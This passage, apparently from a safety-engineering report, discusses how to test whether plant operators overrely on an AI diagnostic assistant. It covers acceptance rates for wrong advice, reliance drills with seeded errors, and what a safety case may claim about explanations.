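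Lay participants cost less to recruit than operators, but their results may not apply to operators. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When it also gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Expertise may help people reject a wrong answer shown on its own, but not one that is well argued. If so, an assessor can't assume that experts would do better than lay people by some fixed amount.

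Trust and satisfaction ratings are poor substitutes for acceptance rates. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a language-model search tool than with ordinary search, even when the tool led them to less accurate decisions.

Pooling accuracy across right and wrong advice can hide the errors people accept, as it did in the used-car study. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the gains from right recommendations also outweighed the losses from wrong ones.

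Results from one task can also overstate or understate how well explanations will work on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law-school admission questions agreed most often with right predictions, and recovered most often from wrong ones, when they saw explanations written by a language model. In another of the paper's tasks, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. A supplier whose explanations worked well in document review therefore still has to show that they work in fault diagnosis.

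Finally, the supplier may update the model after the test. Even if the new version makes fewer mistakes, it can make different ones and explain them differently. The plant's contract should fix the version or require notice of changes. After an update, engineers can run the new version on the same fault records and grade its errors again. If the errors are harder to catch or the explanations read differently, the old acceptance rates no longer apply, and operators need to repeat the test.

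### Drills after the assistant is in service

A simulator test shows how operators respond to an assistant before they have worked with it for a year. For checks after that, Hunter and colleagues proposed the reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly degrades an AI system's advice to see whether the user notices. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Their main example is a doctor who uses an AI system to draft replies to patients. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, the system would insert a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the software would block it and point out the mistake.

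Before a drill, the organisation decides what kind of error to insert and assesses the risk. Afterward, it checks for harm, explains the drill's purpose to the user and, if the same person keeps failing, moves from a warning to a training course. Hunter and colleagues would let some users suspend drills when the risk seems too high. In settings such as nuclear command and control, they would run drills only in a training environment. They also worry that drills might make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice.

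In a plant, blocking the "accept" button is not enough, because an operator who believes a diagnosis can phone a fitter or turn a valve by hand. A false diagnosis during a real fault would also cost time that the crew may not have. Drills on fault diagnosis therefore belong on the simulator. Live drills suit slower advice that passes through software, such as a draft work order, with the following safeguards:

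- The software holds the order and can't release it to the maintenance crew or any control system.
- The shift supervisor knows about the drill and can stop it.
- Any real alarm cancels the drill, and the screen immediately marks the advice as false.
- The screen also reveals the drill as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the advice, or after a short time limit.

At one per thousand pieces of advice, drills give little evidence about any one person. An operator who handles 20 pieces of advice a shift for 200 shifts a year will meet about four drills. Someone who accepts half of all wrong advice would pass all four about 6% of the time. Fifty such operators would produce 200 drills a year, enough to estimate the group's wrong acceptance rate to within about seven percentage points. This is a reason to use drills to judge the assistant and its display before judging individuals. A contributor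 to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* similarly suggests sharing the results of such exercises anonymously with the whole team.

It is less clear whether drills would also make operators more vigilant. Airport security has long used a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners it was a test right after they detect it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 trials that always contained one made the students better at finding the Ts in the ordinary trials. When there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared in the added trials. Seeded errors about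 clogged strainers might therefore do little to help operators notice a wrong diagnosis of an electrical fault.

Those added trials also raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. One false work order in a thousand would barely change how often operators expect an error, so such a rare drill is better suited to measuring vigilance than improving it. Seeding has not always been the better remedy either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image.

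Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial in which some of at least 150 medical students would get one or two false suggestions followed by feedback, but they did not test whether such drills reduce overreliance. The explanation given after a drill may matter as much as the drill. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. An operator who has just failed a drill would probably learn more from hearing that the assistant confuses strainers with valves than that it can make mistakes.

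### What a written safety argument may say

A safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its claim about explanations should specify the model version, the display, the operators, the types of fault and the error rate in the test. It should also give both acceptance rates with their intervals.

| Result of the test | What the argument may say | Credit for the explanation as a safeguard |
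|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance clearly fell and correct acceptance held up | "On the simulator, operators accepted 55% of this version's wrong pump diagnoses with the explanation and 65% without it" | The fall, or more cautiously the low end of its interval |
| Correct acceptance rose and wrong acceptance stayed about the same | Operators act on right diagnoses more often | None |
| Both rose | The same, with the extra accepted errors listed as a hazard | None |
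| A small study found no significant difference | The effect lies somewhere within the interval | None |
| No acceptances in 30 trials, and no comparison group | Operators probably accept less than about 10% of errors like these | None |

An explanation is a safeguard only if it reduces the chance that a fault leads to harm. Here, harm can occur only when the assistant is wrong and the operator accepts its advice. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 diagnoses and 50 are wrong. If operators accept 65% of the wrong ones with or without the explanation, about 33 errors get through either way. The explanation might still be worth having because it speeds up correct decisions, but it isn't working as a safeguard. If it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong diagnoses to 55%, it stops about five errors.

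Operators may accept less wrong advice only because they have become suspicious of all advice, in which case they will also reject more right advice. The argument can still include the fall in wrong acceptance, but it must also include the delays from rejected right diagnoses as a hazard.

Even in the good case, the operator still misses about 28 of the 50 errors. The plant needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator's judgment, such as an automatic trip that shuts the process down when it overheats, regardless of the assistant's diagnosis.
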